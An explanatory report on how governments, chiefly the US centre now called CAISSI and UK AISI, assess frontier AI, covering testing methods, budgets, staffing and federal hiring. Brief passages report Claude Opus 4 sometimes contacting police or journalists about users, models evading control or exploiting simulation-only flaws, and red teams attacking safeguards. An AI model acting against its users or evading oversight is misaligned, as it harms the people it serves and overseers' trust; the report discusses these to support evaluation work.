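# Government expertise for assessing and responding to AGI: staffing, advice and international recruitment

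## What governments need to know about AGI, and why they often do not

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions differ on details such as how many kinds of work count and whether a system has to equal an average person or an expert. Democratic governments have to judge what AI systems can already do, how close they are to AGI, and how the state should respond, but most of the people able to make these judgments work for a few companies.

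A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time, so a model may lose the label within a year. Bureaucratic capacity is a government's ability to use its staff, money, authority and procedures to obtain knowledge, make decisions and carry them out. A ministry with excellent testers still lacks this capacity if nobody with the power to act reads their findings.

### "Super intelligence" and the names of the institutes

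Under Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Section 3, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in US law. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, including a spam filter. In the field, the word usually means a theoretical stage beyond AGI at which machines outdo people in every domain, as Business Today explained in *'AI is like fake news'*. Readers could therefore mistake a federal document about ordinary AI for one about systems beyond AGI.

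The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), pointed out that the order changes no statute and that only Congress can alter the legal definition. The president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new definition. Until then, a name such as the Super Intelligence Force does not show that the body deals with machines beyond human ability.

Two government institutes appear throughout the literature, each under more than one name. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and ran an early joint test with its American counterpart under that name.

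That counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evaluates frontier models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. It opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026.

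### What a government has to find out

Governments have questions about advanced AI that go well beyond the technology. Many of the examples below come from *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

- What can models do now? Most of the virologists in one survey expected no AI model to surpass a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work until after 2030. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of experts on a test of that skill, which could help a vaccine researcher or somebody building a weapon.
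- How fast is this changing? In 2022 a group of forecasters and specialists put the chance that an AI system would officially win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3 and 8.6 percent. A Google system did it.
- How far behind are rivals? In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones, and found the Chinese models dearer to use and more open to certain attacks. NIST has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released for anyone to download.
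- What follows for security? In October 2025 Microsoft researchers used openly available AI tools to redesign toxins such as ricin so that the software of DNA-synthesis companies, which screens orders for dangerous sequences, no longer caught them. Some of the repairs remained incomplete at the start of November.
- What follows for jobs? A labour ministry deciding whether to retrain call-centre staff has to know whether a model can handle the whole job or only the easy calls. High test scores do not settle that. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, a synthesis of recent institutional reports, notes that leading systems still fail at some counting and spatial tasks while excelling at much harder ones.
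- What follows for public finance? The International Monetary Fund has estimated that the European Union's AI Act alone could cut the productivity gains from AI by 15 percent. A treasury that writes such gains into its growth forecast needs a view on their size, and also on who will receive them, since a tax system built on wages collects less if profits rise while payrolls shrink.
- Which measures are available? The Defense Production Act lets a US president demand information from companies for national defence. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make AI developers report on their work, Trump dropped the requirement in January 2025, and the act's main powers expired that September. Congress had not renewed them by 1 November 2025. An adviser who recommended the act that week would have recommended a power that the president no longer had.

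The answers also go out of date quickly. One common measure of progress is a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon was five minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released two and a half years later.

Egan and colleagues compare this measure with the government's own timetable. In January 2025 Trump ordered his staff to write an AI plan within 180 days. During that period the time horizon of the best models nearly tripled, and the top score on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, rose from 41.7 to 62.4 percent. A description of the best models written on the first day would have been out of date by the time the plan was signed on the last. Agencies face the same problem when they take six months to fill a vacancy or fix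 their budgets a year ahead.

METR, the research organisation behind the measure, added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A government that wants to keep following progress therefore needs people who can build new tests as well as people who can interpret the existing ones. A horizon for software work also transfers poorly to other kinds of work, such as deciding benefit claims.

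### Why the companies know more

Governments understood some earlier technologies because they had paid for and directed the work. Los Alamos, a government laboratory, led the work on the atomic bomb, and the early internet grew out of research at a defence agency. By contrast, private companies have dominated the current kind of AI from the start.

Governments often lack this knowledge partly because they lack computing power. According to figures cited by Egan and colleagues, the United States holds about three quarters of the world's computing power for AI, and private owners hold almost 94 percent of that share. People learn how frontier models behave largely by training them and running experiments on them, and few public bodies can afford to do this at scale. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists judged the US government's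 capacity insufficient for the most extreme risks and proposed giving an enlarged CAISI its own secure computing facilities. Pay is another reason, because the skills needed to test a model well are also used to train one, and companies pay far more for training.

Governments also lack information because most leading American developers keep their models' code and weights secret. (Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves.) The developers' staff see unfinished models months before anybody else, and some have had contractual reasons to keep quiet. In 2024 anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the US financial regulator that their contracts obliged them to tell the company if they spoke to government regulators. OpenAI released former employees from these terms after public criticism. But even leading researchers cannot fully explain why a model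 produces a particular output, so a government with complete access would still not learn everything it wanted to know.

Governments' access to unreleased models depends mostly on developers' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American institute test their models before release, and also gave UK AISI early access. Egan and colleagues doubted that such arrangements would last, because a company that reports a danger can look worse than one that never checked for it. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the police or journalists about users' misconduct, it drew criticism, although later tests found similar behaviour in competitors' models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer against helping the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

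So far the number of agreements has gone up. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as ExecutiveGov reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. In June 2026 Trump signed a further order intended to let officials preview powerful new models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. These developments count only somewhat against the gloomier forecast, because a company can sign an agreement and still show the testers little, and 30 days is a short time to examine a model, brief a minister and prepare a defence.

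AI companies lack classified knowledge of weapons, foreign intelligence services and weak points in national infrastructure. This is why Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to find out whether its models pose nuclear risks. Neither the company nor the agency can do that assessment alone. A government without technical staff therefore cannot independently check what companies tell it, and it can make little use of its own secrets in testing because nobody can turn them into questions for a model.

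### Three capacities

Egan and colleagues divide what a government needs into three capacities. Their report focuses on the United States and national security and covers jobs and taxes only briefly, but the same division would fit most democracies.

They call the first "situational awareness", meaning the ability to detect new AI capabilities and risks and to understand what they mean for the country. They argue that governments need early warning because many of the best responses to a dangerous capability lie outside AI, such as power grid defences and stocks of medical supplies, and take a long time to build. Testing the most advanced models provides some of that time, since abilities that first appear in them tend to appear soon afterwards in cheaper, foreign or freely downloadable models. The value of the warning depends heavily on how soon this happens, which the authors do not say.

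Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly when the evidence justifies it. A typical US regulation takes two to three years from proposal to effect, and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, took more than a year to pass Congress. Some decisions cannot wait that long. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can automate catastrophic cyberattacks, governments cannot retrieve the copies by making a rule later. Egan and colleagues want officials to write policy playbooks in advance that list, for each kind of danger, the suitable legal powers and the people who must be told.

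They accept that speed must not weaken democratic accountability. Biden's use of the Defense Production Act shows how the two can conflict, since critics objected that he had stretched a defence law to regulate private industry in peacetime. Legislatures can also move fast when they want to. In March 2020 the CARES Act, the American pandemic relief package, went from first negotiations to the president's signature in little more than a week. But by then the emergency was obvious to everyone, and the playbooks are meant for the weeks before an emergency becomes obvious.

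The last capacity is incident response, which means containing the damage from a serious AI incident and learning from it. Even good monitoring will miss some problems, and one failure could hit infrastructure, finance and defence at once, crossing agency boundaries. Egan and colleagues also fear that a badly handled incident would turn the public against the whole technology, and they cite nuclear power as a precedent. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet after it and the far worse disaster at Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. Their fear is reasonable, but the comparison is weak evidence on its own. Public support fell even though the safety systems at Three Mile Island worked, so handling an incident competently may protect people but not the industry's reputation.

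The capacities depend on one another. Officials use test results to decide which rules to reconsider, emergency teams get their authority to act from rules prepared in advance, and testers learn from incidents what they overlooked. All this comes from a think tank's proposal, which is based on analogy and known weaknesses in American procedure. Nobody has yet compared governments with and without these capacities.

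### Preparing for something that may not come

A sceptic could accept everything said about companies and still object to paying for a government team to watch for AGI. AGI may be decades away, or the term may be too vague to plan around. If experts cannot agree on what would count as AGI, the team cannot tell when its real work has begun, and what its members know about today's models will be out of date long before AGI arrives. The money could instead pay for fraud investigators or hospital inspectors.

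There is some support for this. In early 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Egan and colleagues take AI risk seriously, but they regard the fears behind that call as speculative and think a pause would have deprived the country of important breakthroughs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress, and Xavier reports that the OECD found too little evidence to rule any of them out. If progress did plateau, an AGI office would have very little to do.

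The usual reply is that most of the same skills help with the risks of present systems. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and some kinds of hacking. Joint work with CAISI and UK AISI helped OpenAI and Anthropic find holes in the safeguards of models already in public use, which was useful whatever happens in 2030. Xavier makes a more general version of the argument. He starts from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in a bad rule and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. He recommends institutions that stay useful whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. He has not tested the idea on any real institution, but the basic logic is sound. If progress stalls, a good tester can still check the systems that tax offices and hospitals buy. If progress is rapid, a government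 that starts recruiting only when the danger is obvious will have to compete with companies for people it needed a year earlier.

The reply supports hiring people who can test models, interpret the results for a minister and plan for a large cyberattack. It gives much weaker support for hiring specialists who work only on AGI, which may never be built, and it does not establish how large a team should be. A government could use the "if-then" triggers Xavier suggests for these less certain decisions. It could hire now for the skills needed to address present risks, and decide in advance which test results would justify a bigger commitment.

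## The staff, skills and budget of a government assessment team

An assessment team is a group inside government that tests AI models, follows AI progress and briefs decision-makers. The main examples here are UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The number and kind of people such a team needs depend on what its assessments involve. In one UK AISI test, for example, a model attempts a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Officials can use a test like this to find out whether a model could do the work of a skilled human attacker by itself.

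### One assessment from start to finish

The team first needs access to the model, and it matters a good deal which version it gets. Developers train their public models to refuse requests for help with an attack, so a tester who uses the public version may measure how often the model refuses instead of what it can do. The AI Security Institute lists access to leading models before release, and a privileged view of how the companies develop them, among its main resources. To get such access, a team needs people who can negotiate with a company's lawyers, and security engineers whom the company trusts with an unreleased product. The usual problem is that access comes late. The US agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

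Next, the team has to choose which danger to test for. UK AISI's research covers the use of AI in cyberattacks, the strength of developers' safeguards, models' ability to copy themselves or evade control, and their influence on people's views, among other subjects. Each needs its own tests. A 32-step network attack can test whether a model is able to break into an organisation with little human help, but it is a poor guide to whether the same model helps a beginner write a convincing fraudulent email. Choosing the threat requires people who know how real attackers work, often from a background in intelligence or cyber defence. Teams go wrong when they pick a threat because it is easy to score. A testing team will rarely have enough expertise of its own on biological and nuclear threats, and IFP expects the American centre to build those tests with the departments of Homeland Security and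 Energy.

Software engineers then build the task. For a network attack, they set up computers, user accounts and deliberate weaknesses, and write a program that records the model's progress. Security specialists should attempt the task themselves to check that it is solvable and learn how long it takes a person. A faulty task can make a model look less capable than it is, for example if a simulated server keeps crashing, or more capable, if an engineer leaves a password in the wrong file. A simulation may also lack the security staff who would watch a real network. A new team can use the many tools that UK AISI publishes, including its Inspect testing software.

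The length of the attack makes the score hard to interpret, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does. If a model had the same chance of success at every step and no second try, a 90 percent chance per step would let it complete all 32 steps about 3 percent of the time. That figure would rise to 19 percent with a 95 percent chance per step, and to 72 percent with a 99 percent chance. These percentages only illustrate the effect, since real steps vary in difficulty and models do try again. A team that counted only complete successes would notice the danger late, so it should also record how many steps each attempt completed.

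Elicitation, the next stage, means getting the best performance out of a model. That performance depends increasingly on the model's scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and run commands. IFP points out that testers have to experiment to find the setup that works best. Hands-on experience with AI models matters most at this stage. A tester without it may accept a poor first score and report that the model cannot attack a network, when a criminal with better scaffolding could make it succeed. Too few attempts can mislead in the same way, because a model that completes the attack in one run out of ten on average will still fail ten runs in a row about 35 percent of the time.

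After the runs, the team reads the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. IFP describes testers working through hundreds of pages to see whether a model tried every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An AI agent, a system that works through a task without a person directing each step, may book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss. In the network test, a model might reach the last machine through a flaw that exists only in the simulation. A security specialist needs many hours to catch this, and an understaffed team will be tempted to trust the score.

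The team then has to judge what the result means outside the laboratory, and a common mistake is to treat the score as the probability of harm. If a model completes the whole attack in some of its runs, the risk to hospitals depends on how closely the simulation resembles a hospital's network, what a run costs, who can use the model and whether its safeguards would stop them. UK AISI has a separate group for testing safeguards. Its *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 30 September 2026, describes a group that attacks the safeguards of frontier models to find out how they fail. A dangerous ability may call for monitoring if the safeguards are strong, or an urgent warning if they are weak. The person who makes this judgement has to understand both the test and the sector at risk.

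Finally, the team briefs officials. UK AISI's red team shares its findings with developers, senior British officials and other governments. A developer wants the technical details of a flaw to fix it, whereas a minister wants to know whether to warn the banks. The briefer therefore has to understand the test well enough to answer questions about it, and the minister's job well enough to choose the few details the minister needs. The briefer also has to explain which decision a result affects, because a minister learns very little from hearing only how many steps a model completed. IFP complains that such briefings are infrequent in Washington because there are too few experts to give them, and that they tend to be vague and sanitised.

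### Skills that model testing leaves out

Scientists and engineers do most of this work. UK AISI advertises separate roles for research scientists, who choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, and research engineers, who build the systems needed to run the experiments. Staff can move between the two roles. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and organises much of its research by type of risk. A smaller institute could hardly dedicate a whole group to attacking safeguards. UK AISI also has policy, operations and strategy staff, some of whom came from the prime minister's office and the national security services.

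The American job description is broader. CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" in its Frontier Assessment team. The duties include:

- inventing new ways to evaluate AI, and running tests on American and foreign systems
- tracking AI progress, competition between states and threats to national security
- assessing economically important capabilities, and following how AI spreads through the economy
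- helping other teams to assess cyber, biological and chemical risks
- building and maintaining the testing software
- explaining the findings to officials.

No one person is likely to be good at every duty on the list. The notice allows for people who work alone and people who lead teams, so the centre presumably expected to divide the duties among several recruits. But every applicant needed experience related to information technology, as well as experience in machine learning or software engineering. A labour economist who had never built software or worked on AI would not have qualified, although part of the job is economics. The centre may hire economists in other ways, but a government that recruits only through notices like this one will probably build a team that is stronger on the first half of the list than on the second.

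Ministers usually ask about next year, but a test only measures what a model can do on the day, so answering them is a forecaster's job. For the network attack, a useful forecast might give the probability that a freely downloadable model will complete all 32 steps by a certain date. The forecaster then records such estimates and checks how they turned out, so that officials learn how much weight to give them. Officials should not give them too much weight, because even forecasters who were trying hard to be accurate underrated AI's chances at the 2025 mathematics olympiad.

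Economists have to estimate how a capability will affect work. Suppose a model can answer most calls to an insurance company. Whether the company dismisses its staff also depends on wages, what customers will tolerate and who is liable for a wrong answer. A labour economist can estimate how many jobs could be lost under different assumptions, and a fiscal economist can then work out the loss of income tax and the extra spending on unemployment benefits. Both need tax office data that a testing team does not have. It may therefore make more sense to leave most of these economists in the finance ministry and attach one or two to the assessment team to tell their ministry colleagues which technical findings matter.

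Lawyers are useful well before anyone drafts a regulation. They negotiate what testers may do with a company's unreleased model and which findings the testers may share with other agencies. They also tell officials which legal powers the government has. The lapse of the Defense Production Act in 2025 showed that officials cannot take these powers for granted.

Intelligence analysts have to judge what a foreign laboratory can do when nobody will hand over its models for testing, using evidence that is incomplete and perhaps deliberately misleading. They need technical colleagues who can tell them which clues to look for, such as a large purchase of chips. IFP's cheaper version of the American centre would have little capacity to advise the intelligence agencies on what to collect.

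Explaining results to ministers is a skill of its own. The CAISI notice lists oral communication as one of four basic requirements, and UK AISI's interviews usually include a discussion with staff from outside the technical teams. Both are sensible, but an interviewer could test the skill more directly by asking a candidate to explain a real transcript to a non-specialist in five minutes.

### What a team costs

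IFP has published a fairly detailed estimate of what CAISI would need. IFP is advocating for Congress and the administration to give the centre more money, but it shows enough of its working for readers to check much of the estimate.

IFP started from the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the commerce secretary had given the centre. It spoke to people at leading testing organisations, compared their staffing, and priced two versions of the centre. A limited centre would cost $26 million a year. It would run basic tests for the most serious risks and do some research on foreign AI, but it would have little time for industry or international partners. An equipped centre would carry out all the tasks and cost up to $84 million. Its four areas of work are:

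- bringing frontier AI expertise into government, through hiring, hackathons and joint research: $3.5 million
- developing tests and standards: $24.6 million
- following the field and running the tests: $13.7 million
- distributing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry: $10.2 million.

IFP assumes that everyone earns $195,200, the top of the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing them at NIST, the agency that houses the centre, giving about $351,000 per person. Dividing the four sums by this figure gives 10, 70, 39 and 29 people, or 148 in total.

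The four areas add up to only $52 million. IFP then adds leaders and support staff, a further 10 percent for overhead, and after that 10 percent for outside contracts and 8 percent for computing. The whole calculation is therefore:

total cost = number of people × $351,360 × 1.10 × 1.18

Each person costs about $456,000 a year with all costs included, so $84 million would pay for about 184 people and $26 million for about 57. The larger centre would spend around $5.7 million on computing and around $7.1 million on outside contracts.

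IFP's staffing figures are not entirely consistent. A total of 184 staff leaves 36 people for leadership, operations, briefing and support. But IFP says it used a ratio of one support worker to between six and ten technical staff, which would mean only 15 to 25 people in those roles and a total cost of $74 million to $79 million. The equipped centre is therefore best treated as having between 163 and 184 staff.

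Salaries greatly affect how many people a budget can pay for. If salaries and all other employment costs doubled, $84 million would pay for about 92 people instead of 184, and keeping all 184 would cost $168 million. If only salaries doubled, $84 million would pay for about 118 people, and keeping all 184 would cost about $131 million. The actual figures would probably fall between these, because some other costs, such as pension contributions, rise with pay, while others, such as rent, do not.

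IFP does not seem to have inflated its cost per person, because the administration's own request implies a similar figure. For 2027 the administration requested an extra $16.053 million for the centre and 34 new posts for AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. That is about $472,000 per post, compared with IFP's $456,000, although some of the posts may be elsewhere in NIST, so the match could be partly luck. IFP's preference for a larger centre would have more influence on its estimate of staff numbers, which depends on how thoroughly the centre should do each task.

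Some of IFP's assumptions may make its estimate too low. IFP expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, which would let engineers move on to other work. METR's trouble measuring Claude Mythos Preview suggests that at least some tests will become outdated much sooner. IFP also concedes that the single salary it assumes is too low for senior technical staff, although it is too high for administrators. The $5.7 million allowance for computing is also small compared with the British public computing programme to which UK AISI has priority access, which is worth more than £1.5 billion.

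IFP points out that $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The comparison makes the sum look small, but it doesn't help determine how many testers the government needs.

### What the two institutes actually have

The American centre has far less money than either version would cost. For the 2026 budget year, which ended in September, Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for it out of at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, according to Federal Budget IQ. The centre also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

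The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government. IFP spreads the loan over 2025 and 2026, which brings its estimate to about $15 million a year. The loan is a weak basis for hiring permanent staff because it doesn't cover 2027 and the centre may have to repay much of it. In February 2024 the fund began requiring at least 50 percent repayment on new investments, and since May 2025 it has preferred full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

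The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, which would add $16 million to the existing budget of about $11 million. The House Science Committee's paper assigns about $11 million of the increase to evaluating American and foreign systems and $5 million to research and published evaluations of frontier models. IFP notes that the administration prepared this request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both of which were markedly better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks without human help.

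The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two thirds of the cut is money for one-off projects that Congress had added in 2026, so NIST's regular work would lose less than the total. But its biotechnology programme would lose $19 million, which could make it harder for the centre to borrow biologists from elsewhere in NIST.

Members of Congress have proposed two other figures. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsored a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to provide it in a separate spending law. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He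 proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a hearing in July that the centre could use more resources, without naming a sum.

The table uses IFP's formula to estimate how many staff these sums could fund. The last column gives a range because other employment costs might or might not rise with salaries. The centre's real staff numbers may differ from these estimates.

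| Annual sum | Origin | People at IFP's cost | People if salaries double |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, 2026 | 22 | 11–14 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half the loan | 33 | 16–21 |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill | 44 | 22–28 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 57 | 29–37 |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 59 | 30–38 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 184 | 92–118 |
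| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 219 | 110–141 |

UK AISI has £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, slightly more than IFP's equipped centre would cost. The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which is roughly the ratio of $10 million to $86 million. That ratio is the better guide to what the American centre can count on each year. Adding half the loan raises the American figure to $15 million, about one-sixth of the British budget, which better reflects what the centre had available to spend in 2026. IFP calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its total government budget on its centre as Britain does on UK AISI, the centre would receive $850 million a year.

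These ratios are imperfect comparisons. UK AISI also researches remedies and gives grants to outside scientists, so some of its money goes to work other than testing. On the other hand, it lists its priority access to public computing separately from its £66 million. The gap in resources is large by any of these measures, but the budget ratios do not measure differences in testing capacity.

Congress had passed none of the regular 2027 spending bills when the budget year began on 1 October 2026, and it had still not settled the budget by mid-November. A temporary law funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to a congressional analysis reported in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) gives the same deadline for the science agencies.

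The two chambers differ considerably on NIST's funding. The House committee sent its bill to the full chamber in May (House Appropriations Committee, *H.R. 8845*, 2026). According to a summary by the committee's Democrats, the bill provides $725 million for NIST's main research account, excluding local projects, close to the White House's request of $729 million for that account. The Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, well above the $854 million request, but has no separate figure for CAISSI.

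If Congress keeps extending the 2026 levels, the centre will have about $10 million and no loan, a third less than in 2026. NIST could make up some of the difference. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can decide how to spend roughly 70 percent of the main research account, though they would have to take the money from other laboratories. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, usually worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could pay the centre to run tests for them, though IFP regards such payments as a stopgap.

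### How far AI tools can replace staff

A government that cannot afford 184 people may hope that AI will do some of their work, and to some extent it already does. UK AISI's red team builds automated methods of attacking safeguards, including some that use one language model to attack another, so a few engineers can try far more attacks than they could write by hand.

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US government should adopt AI faster. Vaintrob argues that officials who work at the old speed will be unable to keep up with problems that AI makes faster and more complicated, and that companies using AI well will gain money and influence that a slower government cannot check. She adds that an agency that avoids AI now may adopt it in a hurry after a crisis, with no time to test it or train staff. When she wrote, private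 job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to relate to AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. One use she imagines is rapid testing of new AI systems at NIST.

The time savings so far look useful but modest. Gray Barrett, an official at the US State Department, estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). In a 40-hour week this is 5 percent, so a team of 100 would gain the equivalent of five people. The estimate is the department's own and comes from ordinary office work. A team that reads transcripts all day might save much more.

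Vaintrob also sets out the main objection, dependence on suppliers. Companies that provide the government's AI could exploit that position to win special advantages or escape oversight. A government without experienced staff would struggle to compare their products or notice problems. The risk is greater for an assessment team, because many of the best tools come from the companies whose models it tests. A model that checks test transcripts may overlook mistakes made by a similar model. The supplier might also learn what the government is testing for, or withdraw the tool during a dispute.

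A team can reduce this dependence by using another developer's model as the checker, or by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Either way, it needs people who can tell whether the checker works. Vaintrob therefore recommends hiring technical staff and raising their pay, as well as adopting AI faster.

Agencies may turn to AI because they have already lost staff. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Agriculture Department, said at an event in October 2026 that keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who supervises what an AI system does, had become "untenable". He said that cutbacks had left the department without the people and contractors for this, so AI tools would have to do the work and report back. He would let the tools run unsupervised only if they had minimal access and the agency had analysed its networks, isolated part of them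 and set up continuous monitoring. At the same event Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended human review and compared careless use of AI to giving a gun to a child.

Rojas is one official talking about running a department's computer systems, and his remarks are not evidence that AI can work safely without review. His reason for dropping review was a shortage of staff. But his conditions also require skilled staff to analyse the networks and respond when monitoring finds a problem, so a department that has cut those staff too cannot meet them.

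An assessment team can greatly reduce its reading by having a model sort the transcripts. People then read every transcript the model marks as suspicious and a random sample of the rest. If 60 randomly chosen transcripts from a large unmarked pile contain no serious mistake, the team can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the pile do. The people reading the sample must still be able to recognise a serious mistake.

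## Hiring and paying technical experts in the civil service

A government that has the money for an assessment team still has to find technical experts, persuade them to accept civil service pay and get them through the hiring process. US federal hiring took an average of 101.2 days in fiscal year 2023, four days longer than in fiscal year 2021, according to FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*.

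### A normal federal hire

Most federal civil servants enter through the competitive service, in which agencies advertise a job openly and compare the applicants on merit. Congress created the system in 1883 to stop politicians from handing out jobs to their supporters. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, has a timetable for completing such a hire in 80 days. OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap* allows these maximum times:

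| Step | Who is responsible | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Check the need, request the hire, review the job description | Manager, with the personnel office | 3 |
| Analyse the job and choose how to test applicants | Manager and personnel office | 5 |
| Write and post the announcement | Personnel office | 2 |
| Receive applications | Personnel office | 10 |
| Check and rank the applicants | Personnel office | 15 |
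| Send the manager a list of eligible candidates | Personnel office | 1 |
| Interview, check references and choose | Manager | 15 |
| Make a tentative offer | Personnel and security offices | 3 |
| Start the background investigation | Personnel and security offices | 10 |
| Make the official offer | Personnel office | 2 |
| Bring the recruit into the job | Personnel office | 14 |

The timetable predates new limits on hiring. In January 2025 Trump froze most civilian hiring, although GAO, Congress's auditor, notes that agencies could still recruit for some posts, including those in national security and public safety. That October he ordered every agency to set up a committee that must approve each vacancy before it is filled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025).

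Once a post has approval, the agency advertises it on the government's jobs website. Since 2025, announcements for all but the lowest grades have asked applicants for four essays, including one on how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. This could put off good model testers, whose job may include reporting results that the administration doesn't like.

The personnel office then checks which applicants are eligible, usually only US citizens, and which are qualified. This step has often worked badly for technical jobs. About 90 percent of the competitive announcements open to the public relied entirely on applicants' ratings of their own skills and a personnel officer's reading of their CVs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024). A mediocre applicant who gave themselves the highest rating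 for every skill could therefore outrank a more honest expert.

A law of 2024 and an OPM plan of May 2025 now require at least one proper technical assessment in every competitive hire. Agencies often lack the money for such tests, and personnel staff who understand technical recruitment, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026). (The Partnership is a non-profit organisation that works to improve the federal government.)

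Agencies now rank applicants under the "rule of many". They send the manager the names of everyone who meets a pass mark, or of a fixed number or percentage of the highest-ranked applicants. By law, eligible veterans who pass receive five or ten extra points, which can move them ahead of applicants who scored higher. The manager interviews some of the people on the list and chooses one.

The Federation of American Scientists also found that the average hire took 55 days from the manager's request until the candidate accepted an offer, and another 46 days until the candidate started work. OPM's timetable allows 54 days up to the tentative offer and 26 after it. Nearly all of the delay beyond that timetable therefore came after the candidate had accepted, whether the Federation counted the tentative or the final offer. A researcher with a standing offer from a company may well change their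 mind during those six or seven weeks.

Filling jobs that involve classified information can take much longer. OPM's timetable allows ten days for starting the background investigation but does not cover the time needed to finish it. GAO found that even the fastest 90 percent of first-time Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average as of early 2025, against a goal of 114, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. If the investigation began when the candidate accepted the job, and the candidate could not start work until it was finished, the whole hire would take about 260 days. The Pentagon is building a computer system to speed up vetting but has delayed its completion from 2019 to 2028, IANS's *US security clearances stuck in limbo* reported.

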